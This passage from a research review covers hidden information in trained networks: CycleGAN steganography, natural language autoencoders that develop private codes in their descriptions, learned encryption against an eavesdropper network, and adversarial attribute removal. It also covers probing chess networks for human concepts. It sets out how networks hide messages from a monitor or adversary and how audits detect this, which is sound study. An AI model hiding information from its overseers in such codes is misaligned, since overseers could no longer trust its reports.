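Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map an extra channel for information it couldn't show. Wu and colleagues did something similar inside their network, StegoGAN, with a separate path for features that have no counterpart in the other kind of picture. They also added noise to the picture itself. Without labelled examples, the separate path learned to mark the approximate outlines of place names, motorways and tumours. StegoGAN also invented less content. When translating between two types of brain scan from healthy people, it added tumours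 covering 1.1 of every 10,000 pixels, compared with 21.9 for CycleGAN.

### Disturbing the channel as an audit

The same disturbances can be used to audit a finished pair of networks. This avoids one weakness of the remedies, because frozen networks can't adapt to the disturbance:

1. Run an input through the first network and keep its output.
2. Alter that output in a way that shouldn't matter to a human reader.
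3. Give both versions to the second network and compare the results.
4. Make the same alteration to an output that can't contain a hidden message, such as a real map, and compare again.

The fourth step is to add slight noise to a real map, as a control for ordinary fragility. If that also ruins $G$'s photograph, the first comparison shows little about what $F$ sent. Chu and colleagues applied noise only to generated maps, although the roof dots that reappeared are direct evidence of a message. Bashkirova and colleagues made a related comparison, running the round trip in both directions. CycleGAN's error grew in proportion to the noise when the trip started from a map, but when it started from a photograph, the error rose quickly and then levelled off, as it would if even a little noise had wiped out a message.

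If the reconstruction still works after a disturbance, an auditor learns only that it didn't depend on what the disturbance removed, so the choice of disturbance also matters. For example, restoring a map's official colours removes any message in the faint differences between shades, but not one in the arrangement of the permitted colours.

### The same test on text

A natural language autoencoder uses the same round trip, with text in the middle. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced a version in which one network describes a language model's activations in words and a second rebuilds the activations from the description. According to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, the two networks are trained together to reconstruct the activations well, and the descriptions also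 become more informative during training.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested whether false descriptions could still help the second network with its reconstruction. In small artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where every fact was known, Dingeto changed one claim at a time and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction depended on some false claims. The two networks had developed a private code, in which a wrong word could still give the second network useful information. The set-up had no discriminator, which supports the view that a hidden channel can develop through cooperation alone.

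Dingeto then replaced the second network with one that had never seen the first network's descriptions. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent, while true claims kept their effect. If the replacement were simply worse at its task, true claims should have lost their effect too. The same test would work on CycleGAN if $F$'s maps were given to a translator trained separately on real maps.

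The results were different for a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model. Its reconstructions scored 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but Dingeto detected dependence on only about 2 percent of 1,517 specific claims in the descriptions. That figure is a lower bound because the test misses some real dependence. Paraphrasing the descriptions left the score largely unchanged, but masking their content words made it fall sharply. Paraphrasing should have broken a code that relied on exact wording, so the score probably came from the general topic.

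*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev interpreted another system's results in a similar way. The system's descriptions could be used to pick the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but Chalnev took this mainly as confirmation "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

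## Does fooling the training adversary remove the information?

CycleGAN's networks hid information although no loss explicitly required it. Other systems deliberately train one network to hide something, such as the text of a message or a writer's gender, from an opponent that is learning to find it. If the opponent ends up doing no better than chance, the information may be gone, or it may remain in a form that this opponent never learned to detect.

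Researchers can often tell which by training a fresh adversary:

1. Freeze the trained model, so that it can no longer respond to an opponent.
2. Run many examples through it, and save the outputs or internal activations that the training adversary used to receive.
3. Train a new adversary from random weights to recover the hidden information from them. Repeat this a few times.
4. Test the new adversaries on further examples, and compare their best score with guessing and with the training adversary's final score.

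A new adversary that reads a model's internal activations is a kind of probe. If it predicts the information better than chance, the activations still contain it, and the training adversary's failure showed only that the model had learned to fool that one adversary. Researchers have audited Go programs in a similar way, by freezing them and training new opponents against them.

### Alice, Bob and Eve

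In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, Abadi and Andersen (2016) trained three networks, Alice, Bob and Eve, without telling them how to encrypt. Alice receives a message and a secret key, and outputs an encrypted message. Bob receives the encrypted message and the key, and tries to reconstruct the original. Eve, the training adversary, receives only the encrypted message. Messages and keys are random strings of $N$ bits, and every message comes with a new key.

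Eve's loss $L_E$ is the number of message bits it gets wrong, and $L_B$ is the same count for Bob. Alice and Bob share the loss

$$L_{AB}=L_B+\frac{(N/2-L_E)^2}{(N/2)^2}.$$

With 16-bit messages, guessing gets 8 bits wrong on average, which makes the second term zero. Alice and Bob aren't trained to push Eve's error higher, because an Eve that got all 16 bits wrong could get them all right by flipping its answers. The penalty for small leaks is mild, rising only to 0.016 if Eve gets 7 bits wrong. Abadi and Andersen acknowledge that their trained networks usually let Eve do slightly better than guessing.

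Training alternated between one batch for Alice and Bob and two for Eve. In one run, Bob's error fell first, and Eve's fell more slowly. Around step 10,000, Alice and Bob switched to a code that reversed Eve's progress, and by step 15,000 they had more or less met their training objectives.

Of 20 runs with 16-bit messages, 14 initially looked successful, with Bob's error at no more than 0.05 bits and Eve's above 7.3. For each of these 14 runs, Abadi and Andersen froze Alice and Bob and trained Eve from scratch five times, for up to 250,000 steps each time. The best new Eve for each pair got between 4.67 and 6.97 bits wrong, with an average of 6.1 across the pairs. At the lowest error, Eve recovered more than 11 of the 16 bits.

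Abadi and Andersen count 10 of the 20 runs as successes, using a cutoff of 6 wrong bits that they call somewhat arbitrary. By a stricter standard, all 14 codes leaked, since even the worst of these Eves got fewer than 7.3 bits wrong, the level that had counted as secret during training. Picking the best of many scores doesn't explain this, because over a batch of 4,096 messages, the size they used in training, the average for random guessing would almost never differ from 8 wrong bits by more than 0.2.

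They also looked at the code that one successful pair had learned, without attempting a full analysis. The code depends on the key but isn't simply XOR, the obvious candidate, which compares a message bit with a key bit and outputs 1 if they differ. The outputs were often fractions, and flipping one key bit strongly changed three to six of the 16 outputs and slightly changed others, whereas XOR would have changed exactly one. Flipping message bits had similarly scattered effects. These results don't explain how Bob decrypts the code.

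Even knowing that Alice and Bob used XOR wouldn't have been enough to explain Bob, because they could first have shuffled the key into any of about 21 trillion orders, as long as both used the same order. Explaining Bob therefore requires describing what Alice does, but not what Eve does.

In a harder version, a fourth network turned Bob's secret key into a public key that Alice and Eve could both see. Most of these runs failed to produce a secure code. Often the messages seemed secret until a retrained Eve decrypted them nearly as well as Bob did. One run produced a code that withstood five retrained Eves, but Eve broke it after Alice and Bob trained further.

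### Removing a writer's race, gender and age

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) is the best-known test of the same idea on text. It trained networks on Twitter messages. An encoder turned each message into a vector (a list of numbers), and a classifier used the vector to predict either whether the message had contained positive or negative emojis or whether it mentioned another user. An adversary tried to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the same vector. The race labels came from an automatic method based on dialect and location, so they mostly reflect how people write.

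The encoder has to help the classifier and hinder the adversary. If $h(x)$ is the vector for message $x$, $c$ is the classifier, $a$ is the adversary, $y$ is the task label and $z$ is the attribute, the two objectives are

$$\min_{h,c}\;L(c(h(x)),y)-\lambda L(a(h(x)),z)\quad\text{and}\quad\min_a\;L(a(h(x)),z).$$

Gradient reversal, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015, trains all three networks in a single pass. It places an extra layer between the encoder and the adversary that leaves the vector unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back. The adversary's own weights still receive the ordinary gradient, so it improves as usual, but the encoder receives the opposite gradient. If raising one number in the vector would help the adversary, the encoder is updated to lower that number. The setting $\lambda$ controls how strongly the reversed gradient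 affects the encoder.

Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. With emoji sentiment as the task and race as the attribute, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0 percent after 50 passes through the data. But a fresh adversary with the same design, trained and tested on the same messages, reached 56.0 percent, so the encoder had not removed all the information about race.

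The table gives the fresh adversary's accuracy with an ordinary encoder and with an adversarially trained one. The last column shows how many percentage points higher the fresh adversary's accuracy was than the training adversary's.

| Task and attribute | Ordinary encoder | Adversarially trained encoder | Lead over training adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 5.0 |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 9.2 |
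| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 8.0 |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 6.9 |

The lead in the first row is 5.0 points rather than 7.0, probably because Elazar and Goldberg measured each score's distance from 50 percent in either direction. (An adversary that is right 49 percent of the time becomes one that is right 51 percent of the time if someone reverses its answers.)

Adversarial training did remove some information. It cut the fresh adversary's advantage over guessing by 59 percent in the first row, from 14.5 points to 6.0, but by only 16 percent for gender. The training adversary's score did not reflect this difference.

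The encoder failed to remove the information even from the messages it trained on, since a fresh adversary scored between 58.1 and 64.3 percent on a held-back tenth of them. On 166,000 messages the encoder had never processed, the score for sentiment and race was 59.7 percent, so the 56.0 percent in the table somewhat understates the leak.

Strengthening the training adversary helped in some cases but not others. Enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to 8,000 lowered the fresh adversary's score for gender from 58.5 to 55.4 percent. For age, 500 units lowered the score from 57.3 to 54.3 percent, but 5,000 units raised it to 60.2 percent. For race, with sentiment as the task, no larger adversary did better than the original. Increasing $\lambda$ didn't help for race either, and at $\lambda=5$ the sentiment classifier learned nothing.

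Training against five adversaries at once, each with different starting weights, brought the score down to 54.8 percent for race, 54.1 for gender and 55.7 for age. Two adversaries did worse than one for race, at 57.4 percent, and with ten the model could not learn the main task. Some of these differences are small enough that a rerun might change the order of the results. But no setting removed an attribute completely, and combining the methods didn't improve the results.

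### Why a new adversary does better

During training, the encoder only has to fool the current adversary. Suppose the attribute $z$ is +1 or −1 and the encoder outputs the vector $h=(z,-z)$. Either number alone reveals the attribute, but an adversary that adds them always gets $z-z=0$ and can only guess. The encoder's gradient passes through this adversary, so while the adversary's weights stay at (1, 1), nothing pushes the encoder to remove $z$ from either number. A new adversary that subtracts the second number from the first gets $2z$ and always identifies the attribute correctly.

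In real training the adversary would soon change its weights, and the encoder would then change the vector again. The adversary has to learn from an encoder that keeps changing, while a new adversary trained afterward can take as long as it needs to learn from a fixed one. For example, Abadi and Andersen define the goal using the best possible adversary, Eve, for the current encoder, Alice. Finding that Eve after every update would take far too much computation, so they use whichever Eve training has produced so far.

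Elazar and Goldberg tried restarting the adversary regularly and giving it a head start before the encoder began to respond, but neither improved the results. Restarting should have helped if the adversary were merely stuck with bad weights. The failure fits the moving-target account, since a restarted adversary soon faces an encoder that is adapting to it. A more direct test would be to freeze the encoder and continue training the old adversary. If it caught up with the fresh one, that would show it had not been stuck with bad weights.

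Some of the information may also survive because the representations of rare words get few updates during training and so keep a trace of who uses those words. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment ten times and picked out the messages for which at least nine of ten fresh adversaries correctly predicted the writer's race. These messages contained rarer words than those on which the adversaries split evenly. But when the researchers combined parts of a leaky encoder and a cleaner one, most of the leakage came from the part that reads the words in sequence rather than from the word representations.

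Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in mice in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*. They trained an encoder to predict a mouse's age from its gene activity while hiding the animal's sex, the tissue, the measuring platform and the source dataset. The training adversary's predictions got worse even though it had five updates for every two of the encoder's adversarial updates. Yet logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, recovered considerable information about these attributes from the frozen encoder. Giving the adversary more weight usually reduced this information but didn't eliminate it.

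One reason Paul and colleagues suggest is that the training adversary may have been too limited. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because it had several nonlinear layers and should have been able to learn almost any rule that logistic regression could. They also point out that an attribute may be related to age. If one dataset contained mostly old mice, for example, any accurate estimate of age would reveal something about the dataset. This would explain why some information has to remain, but not why the training adversary missed it. The size of the gap between the two adversaries is unclear, because Paul and colleagues scored them with different measures.

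### A proof against every linear classifier

*BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022), a paper on reducing social bias in language models, reports trying adversarial removal and finding it too unstable to use. The paper compares its method with later ones that remove linear information from a finished model. One of these repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute and deletes the directions the classifier used. *LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated search with a formula and proves that no linear classifier can then predict the attribute better than a constant guess.

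A linear classifier here is any predictor of the form $b+Ax$, where $x$ is the vector of activations. The proof covers every loss function that is convex in the prediction, including the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use. For such a loss, averaging the predictions before scoring them can't make the result worse, so for each value of the attribute $z$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(b+Ax,z)\mid z\right]\;\geq\;L\left(b+A\,\mathbb{E}[x\mid z],\,z\right).$$

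The right-hand side depends only on the average vector for that value of $z$. If all the averages are equal, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. Some linear classifier can whenever the averages differ, so making them equal is both necessary and sufficient to protect an attribute against all linear classifiers.

LEACE makes them equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW(x-\mu).$$

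Here $\mu$ is the average of all the vectors. The matrix $W$ rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the directions that correlate with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes the information a linear classifier could have used. For an attribute with two values, this removes at most one direction. In the two-number example, it would move every vector to (0, 0), even though the adversary with weights (1, 1) had detected nothing to remove.

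Unlike adversarial training, LEACE changes a representation after training, so no adversary has to keep up with a changing representation. But its proof doesn't cover nonlinear adversaries, as an example with four points shows. Suppose the attribute is +1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with all four points equally common. The average point for each attribute value is (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. Yet multiplying a point's two coordinates gives its attribute exactly, and a nonlinear adversary could learn to do this.

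Even a linear rule can be right three times out of four on these points, by answering +1 only when the two numbers add up to more than 1. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. A linear rule trained with cross-entropy would always make the same guess, but one chosen for its accuracy could do better. The *LEACE* paper argues that nonlinear erasure may be unnecessary in practice, since research suggests that networks encode many features in linear directions. It also extends the method to deep networks by applying it to each layer in turn.

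He, Li and colleagues (2026) identify two more gaps in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. The first is that the averages come from the data used to compute the formula, so they may differ slightly on new data. The second, more serious gap arises when the attribute is related to the task. The researchers studied chest X-rays that a hospital might share for detecting a collapsed lung, without wanting to reveal which patients had a chest tube. Chest tubes treat collapsed lungs, so the two often occur together.

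Suppose that 80 percent of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20 percent of those without one. After erasure, one number in the shared data might have these averages:

| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| No collapsed lung | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| All patients | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Across all patients, the average score is the same with or without a tube, as the theorem requires. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the average is 0.6 lower for those with a tube. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can use this difference to help infer whether a patient has a tube.

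He and colleagues found this kind of leak on real X-rays. After LEACE, an attack that ignored the diagnosis did worse than guessing the tube from the diagnosis, so a standard audit would have missed the leak. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. They found similar results on celebrity photographs with all four image models they tried.

Their remedy equalises the averages within each diagnosis instead. This keeps more of the information needed for the diagnosis, but the tube can still be partly guessed from the diagnosis. They also prove that when a two-valued task and attribute are related, any method that equalises the averages both overall and within each diagnosis must remove all linear information about the task.

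### When the fresh adversary fails too

A fresh adversary that succeeds proves that the information is present, as any successful probe does, but a failure proves much less. After LEACE, for instance, a fully trained linear probe must fail on the data used to compute the formula. He et al. point out that because this failure is guaranteed in advance, it provides no evidence about new data or other kinds of adversary.

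In the public-key run that withstood five retrained Eves, the message could probably still have been recovered. If the keys had 16 bits, as in the main experiments, there were only 65,536 possible secret keys. Someone with copies of Bob and the key generator could have tried them all, kept one that produced the right public key, and used Bob to decrypt the message. None of the five Eves learned to do this or anything equivalent. XOR with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once leaves no information for any Eve to find, but the audit would end the same way, with Eve guessing.

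A fresh adversary's failure is more informative if the auditor first shows that the adversary can succeed. Elazar and Goldberg tested theirs on ordinary encoders, where it predicted race with 64.5 or 71.5 percent accuracy. If it had failed there, its failure on an adversarially trained encoder would have meant little. It also helps to try several adversary designs, including nonlinear ones, and to test them on data the model hasn't trained on.

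The auditor also has to choose the right chance baseline, which is not always 50 percent. Paul and colleagues measured chance performance by shuffling the attribute labels and retraining the probe. In another experiment, Abadi and Andersen trained Alice to publish an estimate of one quantity while hiding a related one. They compared Eve with a "Blind Eve" that was given only the hidden quantity's distribution. Eve's advantage over Blind Eve shrank to zero, but they report this only for the Eve that took part in training. Given their own experience with retrained Eves, this is weak evidence that the hidden quantity was safe.

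None of these audits requires the training adversary's weights, which supports the view that a frozen model can be examined without them. Those weights may still help explain where the information ended up. In the two-number example, the attribute is stored in a direction that an adversary with weights (1, 1) can't read, so someone who knew those weights could have predicted which direction to check. Researchers who save the training adversary could test whether this also happens in real networks by comparing the directions a fresh adversary relies on with those the old one did not use.

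## Do networks trained by self-play form concepts that people can recognise?

A network that learns a board game by self-play gains nothing from hiding information, because its opponent responds only to its moves, not to its activations. Chess also has centuries of written theory, so researchers can compare a chess network's features with concepts people have already named. They have found many of those concepts, but it is harder to show that the network uses them to choose moves, or to say how much of the network they explain.

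### How AlphaZero learns without human games

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network outputs a probability $p_m$ for each move $m$ and an estimate of the game's result. Training works like this:

1. Start with random parameters.
2. In each position, let the search explore 800 continuations. It spends most of its visits on moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions.
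3. Choose a move according to the number of visits. Do the same for the other side, with the same network, until the game ends.
4. Train the network to predict the search's visits and the game's result.
5. After every 1,000 training steps, use the newest network to play the next games.

Apart from a term that limits overfitting, the loss is

$$-\sum_m \pi_m\log p_m+\text{error in the predicted result},$$

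where $\pi_m$ is the share of visits that went to move $m$. Suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 0.10, but the search spends 600 of its 800 visits on that move. Training then raises the probability towards 0.75. The network learns which moves to prefer by imitating a search that looks further ahead than it does.

### Probing for chess concepts

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studies AlphaZero because it was trained without human games. A network trained on human data might contain human concepts only because they were in the data.

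The researchers defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. A simple one gives 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose hand-written evaluation has separate scores for material (the value of the pieces), mobility, king safety and threats. They added 116 concepts of their own, such as forks, pins and details of pawn structure.

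Each of the network's 20 layers produces 16,384 activations. For each concept, layer and checkpoint, they fitted a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games. If $z_n$ holds the activations for position $n$ and $c_n$ is the value of the concept, the probe for a numerical concept minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(w\cdot z_n+b-c_n)^2+\lambda\left(\lVert w\rVert_1+|b|\right).$$

The second term pushes most of the weights in $w$ to zero, so the probe can use only a small part of the layer and is less able to compute the concept on its own. Its score on new positions, $r^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes that took the raw board as input, to see what the network's computation had added, and probes that predicted random numbers instead of a concept.

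Probes predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation surprisingly well, with an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers from 64,000 training steps onwards. They also did well at detecting whether the player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent threatened checkmate. They were less accurate at predicting Stockfish's general score for threats, and for several pawn concepts their accuracy was near zero at every layer and checkpoint.

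Many of the scores began to rise about 32,000 steps into the million-step training run. The researchers also used the concepts to predict the network's estimate of the result. Material became a useful predictor at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared games between checkpoints before seeing these numbers. He thought the version from 16,000 steps had a crude grasp of material and that later versions differed mainly in king safety. His assessment fits the probe results quite well.

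The probe's errors in predicting Stockfish's evaluation also had a pattern. Among the positions where the prediction was furthest off, there were 12 where it favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore a capture in progress because its search will follow the exchange to the end, while AlphaZero's network may have to take it into account. A probe can therefore score poorly because the network computes something slightly different from the human concept.

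### Openings, and what the final weights leave out

AlphaZero's first moves became less varied during training, whereas those of human players became more varied over the centuries. In recorded games from before 1800, White nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares. The entropy of the first move, a measure of variety, was 0.33 bits, equivalent to about 1.3 equally likely moves. By the end of the twentieth century it was 1.87 bits, or about 3.7 moves. AlphaZero began with all 20 legal first moves about equally likely, at 4.32 bits, and three training runs ended between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, or roughly seven or eight moves. Some of this contrast is built in, because a network with random parameters gives every move about the same probability, so its choices can only narrow.

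Four runs of AlphaZero that differed only in their random starting point came to favour different replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening. Black has two well-known third moves, a knight move and a pawn move, which are about equally good according to chess theory. Two runs gave the knight move probabilities of 92.8 and 88.9 percent, while the other two gave the pawn move 89.2 and 85.8 percent. The final weights show which reply a run gives the higher probability, but to explain why, someone would have to study its earlier checkpoints and games.

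McGrath and colleagues caution that a probe can't distinguish a concept from something that usually accompanies it, and that no score guarantees that the concept is present. A low score doesn't prove that the concept is absent, either. If the network represents a capturable queen at whichever square the queen occupies, a probe limited to a few activations may cover only the most likely squares and miss the rest.

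Interventions would help establish causation, but chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Changing the activations directly could push the network into a state that no real position produces. The 2021 study therefore establishes correlations, as the paper states.

### Testing whether a player uses a concept in Hex

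In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used both probes and tests of play to study a network that another researcher had trained with AlphaZero's method to play Hex. In this game, two players take turns filling cells on a nine-by-nine board, and the first to build a chain between their own two edges wins. Players learn patterns such as the bridge, which is two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one empty cell, the player takes the other and connects the pieces.

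For each of nine patterns, Lovering and colleagues trained probes on boards with and without the pattern. They then rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which kept the information but left no meaningful Hex patterns, and trained new probes. They call the difference in accuracy selectivity. If a probe is right 90 percent of the time on normal boards and 70 percent on rearranged ones, the network has added 20 points.

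The tests of play used 100 boards for each pattern. On each board testing a pattern that helps a player, the player would win by responding correctly and otherwise lose. By the end of training, the program could use all of these patterns to win. It did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. In about a quarter of the relevant tests, it wasted a move on one. Dead cells were also harder to detect with probes than most other patterns. Training rewards only winning, so a player that is already certain to win isn't penalised for wasting a move. Self-play may not produce a concept that people find useful if that concept rarely affects the result.

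During training, the search began to find the right moves first. The network's own move probabilities and its internal representations, as measured by the probes, improved later. Lovering and colleagues conclude that concepts seem to originate in the search and then pass into the network. This is consistent with how the network is trained, since it learns to imitate the search.

But a search can pass such a test without having a concept of a bridge. It can try the moves, find which one loses, and choose the other. The researchers acknowledge that all their tests of helpful patterns could amount to tests of stopping an opponent who is about to win. They also didn't test whether the network's mistakes in representing a pattern cause its mistakes in play. It seems safer to conclude that the search finds the moves and the network later learns to recognise the patterns that call for them.

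### New concepts for four grandmasters

Probes can find only concepts that someone has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people didn't. A later version appeared in 2025, but the numbers here come from the 2023 version.

They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines that it rejected. If $z_t^+$ holds the network's activations $t$ moves into the preferred line and $z_t^-$ those in a rejected line, the method looks for a direction $v$ that solves

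$$\min\lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\geq v\cdot z_t^-\text{ for every }t.$$

The direction must score the preferred line at least as high as the alternative at every depth, while using as few activations as possible. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

Many of these directions could be familiar ideas or accidents of a single position, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. For the first, they chose as a student an earlier checkpoint that rarely picked the same moves as AlphaZero on positions illustrating the candidate concept, then trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students trained on a concept's positions improved more on that concept than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The second kept a direction only if activations from AlphaZero's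 games could reconstruct it better than activations from human games could. It removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates, so 17 or 18 out of every 1,000 would pass both filters.

Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

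| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Their comments suggest that some of the ideas were unfamiliar. One grandmaster called a plan to advance a pawn in front of White's own king "not natural".

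However, the numbers are small, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the grandmasters might have learned to expect AlphaZero's general style of play rather than the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues did include this comparison for the student networks.

They also tested whether concept directions affect AlphaZero's choices. When they shifted the network's activations towards a concept, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme, and the gain was largest for the directions that were most accurate on test data. But people had already labelled these themes, so the experiment doesn't show that the new concepts affect AlphaZero's moves.

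The study shows that people may be able to learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas, but it provides very little evidence about the rest because the researchers selected concepts for being teachable. The 2.4 percent figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The rejected candidates may include noise and familiar ideas, and the first filter tested whether an earlier copy of AlphaZero could learn a concept, not whether a person could.

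### Reading the next move but one

Later work has mostly used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. Recent versions of its network process each of the 64 squares separately and pass information between them through attention, as a language model does between words. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends Schut and colleagues' search for concepts to this network. Other researchers have tested directly whether the information they can read from the network affects its moves.

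Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela's network looks ahead when it runs without a search. They used 22,500 difficult puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version didn't. A probe could predict the player's move after the opponent's reply with 92 percent accuracy.

The researchers tested whether the network uses this information by making a small change to each position that altered the best move. They ran the network on both versions and copied the activations for one square from the altered version into the original. When they did this in a middle layer for the square where the player's second move would land, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The unrelated square with the largest effect in each position lowered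 the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

One attention connection carries information from that square back to the square where the first move lands. Removing this connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. This is much better evidence than a probe alone could provide that the network uses this information, though it covers only hard puzzles that the network solved. Jenner and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to work from the current position without the preceding moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), a follow-up study, used this version because it makes altered positions easier to construct.

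### Correct moves that the network rejects

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the network can compute the right move and still output another. They passed the activations from each intermediate layer straight to the output stage to see which move the network would have produced without the later layers. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not at the end. Nearly half of these had a solution ending in checkmate.

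The look-ahead was still working in these positions. A probe could predict the player's second move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. Removing the connection that Jenner and colleagues identified still made the correct first move less likely. So the look-ahead information affected the output but didn't determine the move. Someone who explained Leela entirely in terms of its look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move in all of these puzzles.

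Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a preference for safe play. The forgotten solutions often sacrifice a piece, while the network's last layers tend to favour moves that protect the king and reduce the opponent's threats. When the researchers shifted the activations in a late layer so that the opponent's threats counted for less, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

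This is good evidence that the preference matters, but the shift may do more than remove an obstacle. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the shifted network solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the shift can't only have been restoring answers that the network had already found. Puzzles reward bold moves, so any push towards attack might help. Shifts in random directions helped much less, which rules out the idea that any disturbance would work as well.

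The training objective doesn't seem to be the cause. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in Leela's training on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 percent of its visits went to the correct move, so the network would have learned to play the solution if these positions had come up in training. They suggest that caution usually works in the games Leela learned from, and that the network is also cautious in rare positions where caution fails.

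### How much of a player can people read?

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed a newer Leela network more completely. They trained sparse replacements for all its layers, similar in purpose to sparse autoencoders, and matched some of the resulting features to chess rules. One feature was active exactly where the player had a pawn. Another marked squares from which the opponent's queen threatened checkmate. Such a threat was present in 67 percent of the cases where that feature was active, but the feature was active in only 10 percent of the cases where the threat was present. The label "queen threatens checkmate" therefore only roughly describes what the feature detects.

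In one position, White could checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 percent and slightly preferred a pawn capture. The researchers found a feature that marks squares defended by the opponent's rook, and activated it on the pawn's square as if the rook defended the pawn. The probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3 percent, which is consistent with the feature's label. Switching off the feature for one of White's own pawns, which had no obvious connection with the checkmate, raised the probability to 90.6 percent. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network had put too much weight on defence, which resembles Sandmann and colleagues' explanation. But this is a single position, and the two studies examined different networks.

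Three chess players rated how consistently the new features responded to the same thing. Features from the two kinds of replacement layer averaged 4.15 and 3.73 out of 5, while the network's own units averaged 2.05. Individual units were much harder to interpret than the extracted features, whereas the dissection of image generators had found many units that matched an object. Some features remained uninterpretable, and the labelled ones in the paper are only examples, so they don't show what proportion of the network people can understand. To estimate that proportion better, researchers could take a random sample of features, weight each one by how much switching it off changes the chosen move, and ask players to label them. The labels would then have to predict the effects of interventions in new positions.

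Researchers seem to have studied Go networks less in this way. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study that applied a similar method to Leela Zero, a Go program, but the study measured only how much different layers' predictions diverged.

None of these experiments shows that competition produced the readable concepts. Material and threats of checkmate matter to anyone who plays chess well, however they learned. Lin and colleagues also cite earlier work that recovered features for the positions of pieces from language models trained on chess games. To isolate the effect of self-play, researchers could train two networks of the same design to similar strength, one by self-play and the other on the evaluations of a conventional chess program. They could then run the same probes and interventions on both. If they found the same concepts in both, the rules of chess would probably be a better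 explanation than competition.

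## Does the learned behaviour hold against other opponents?

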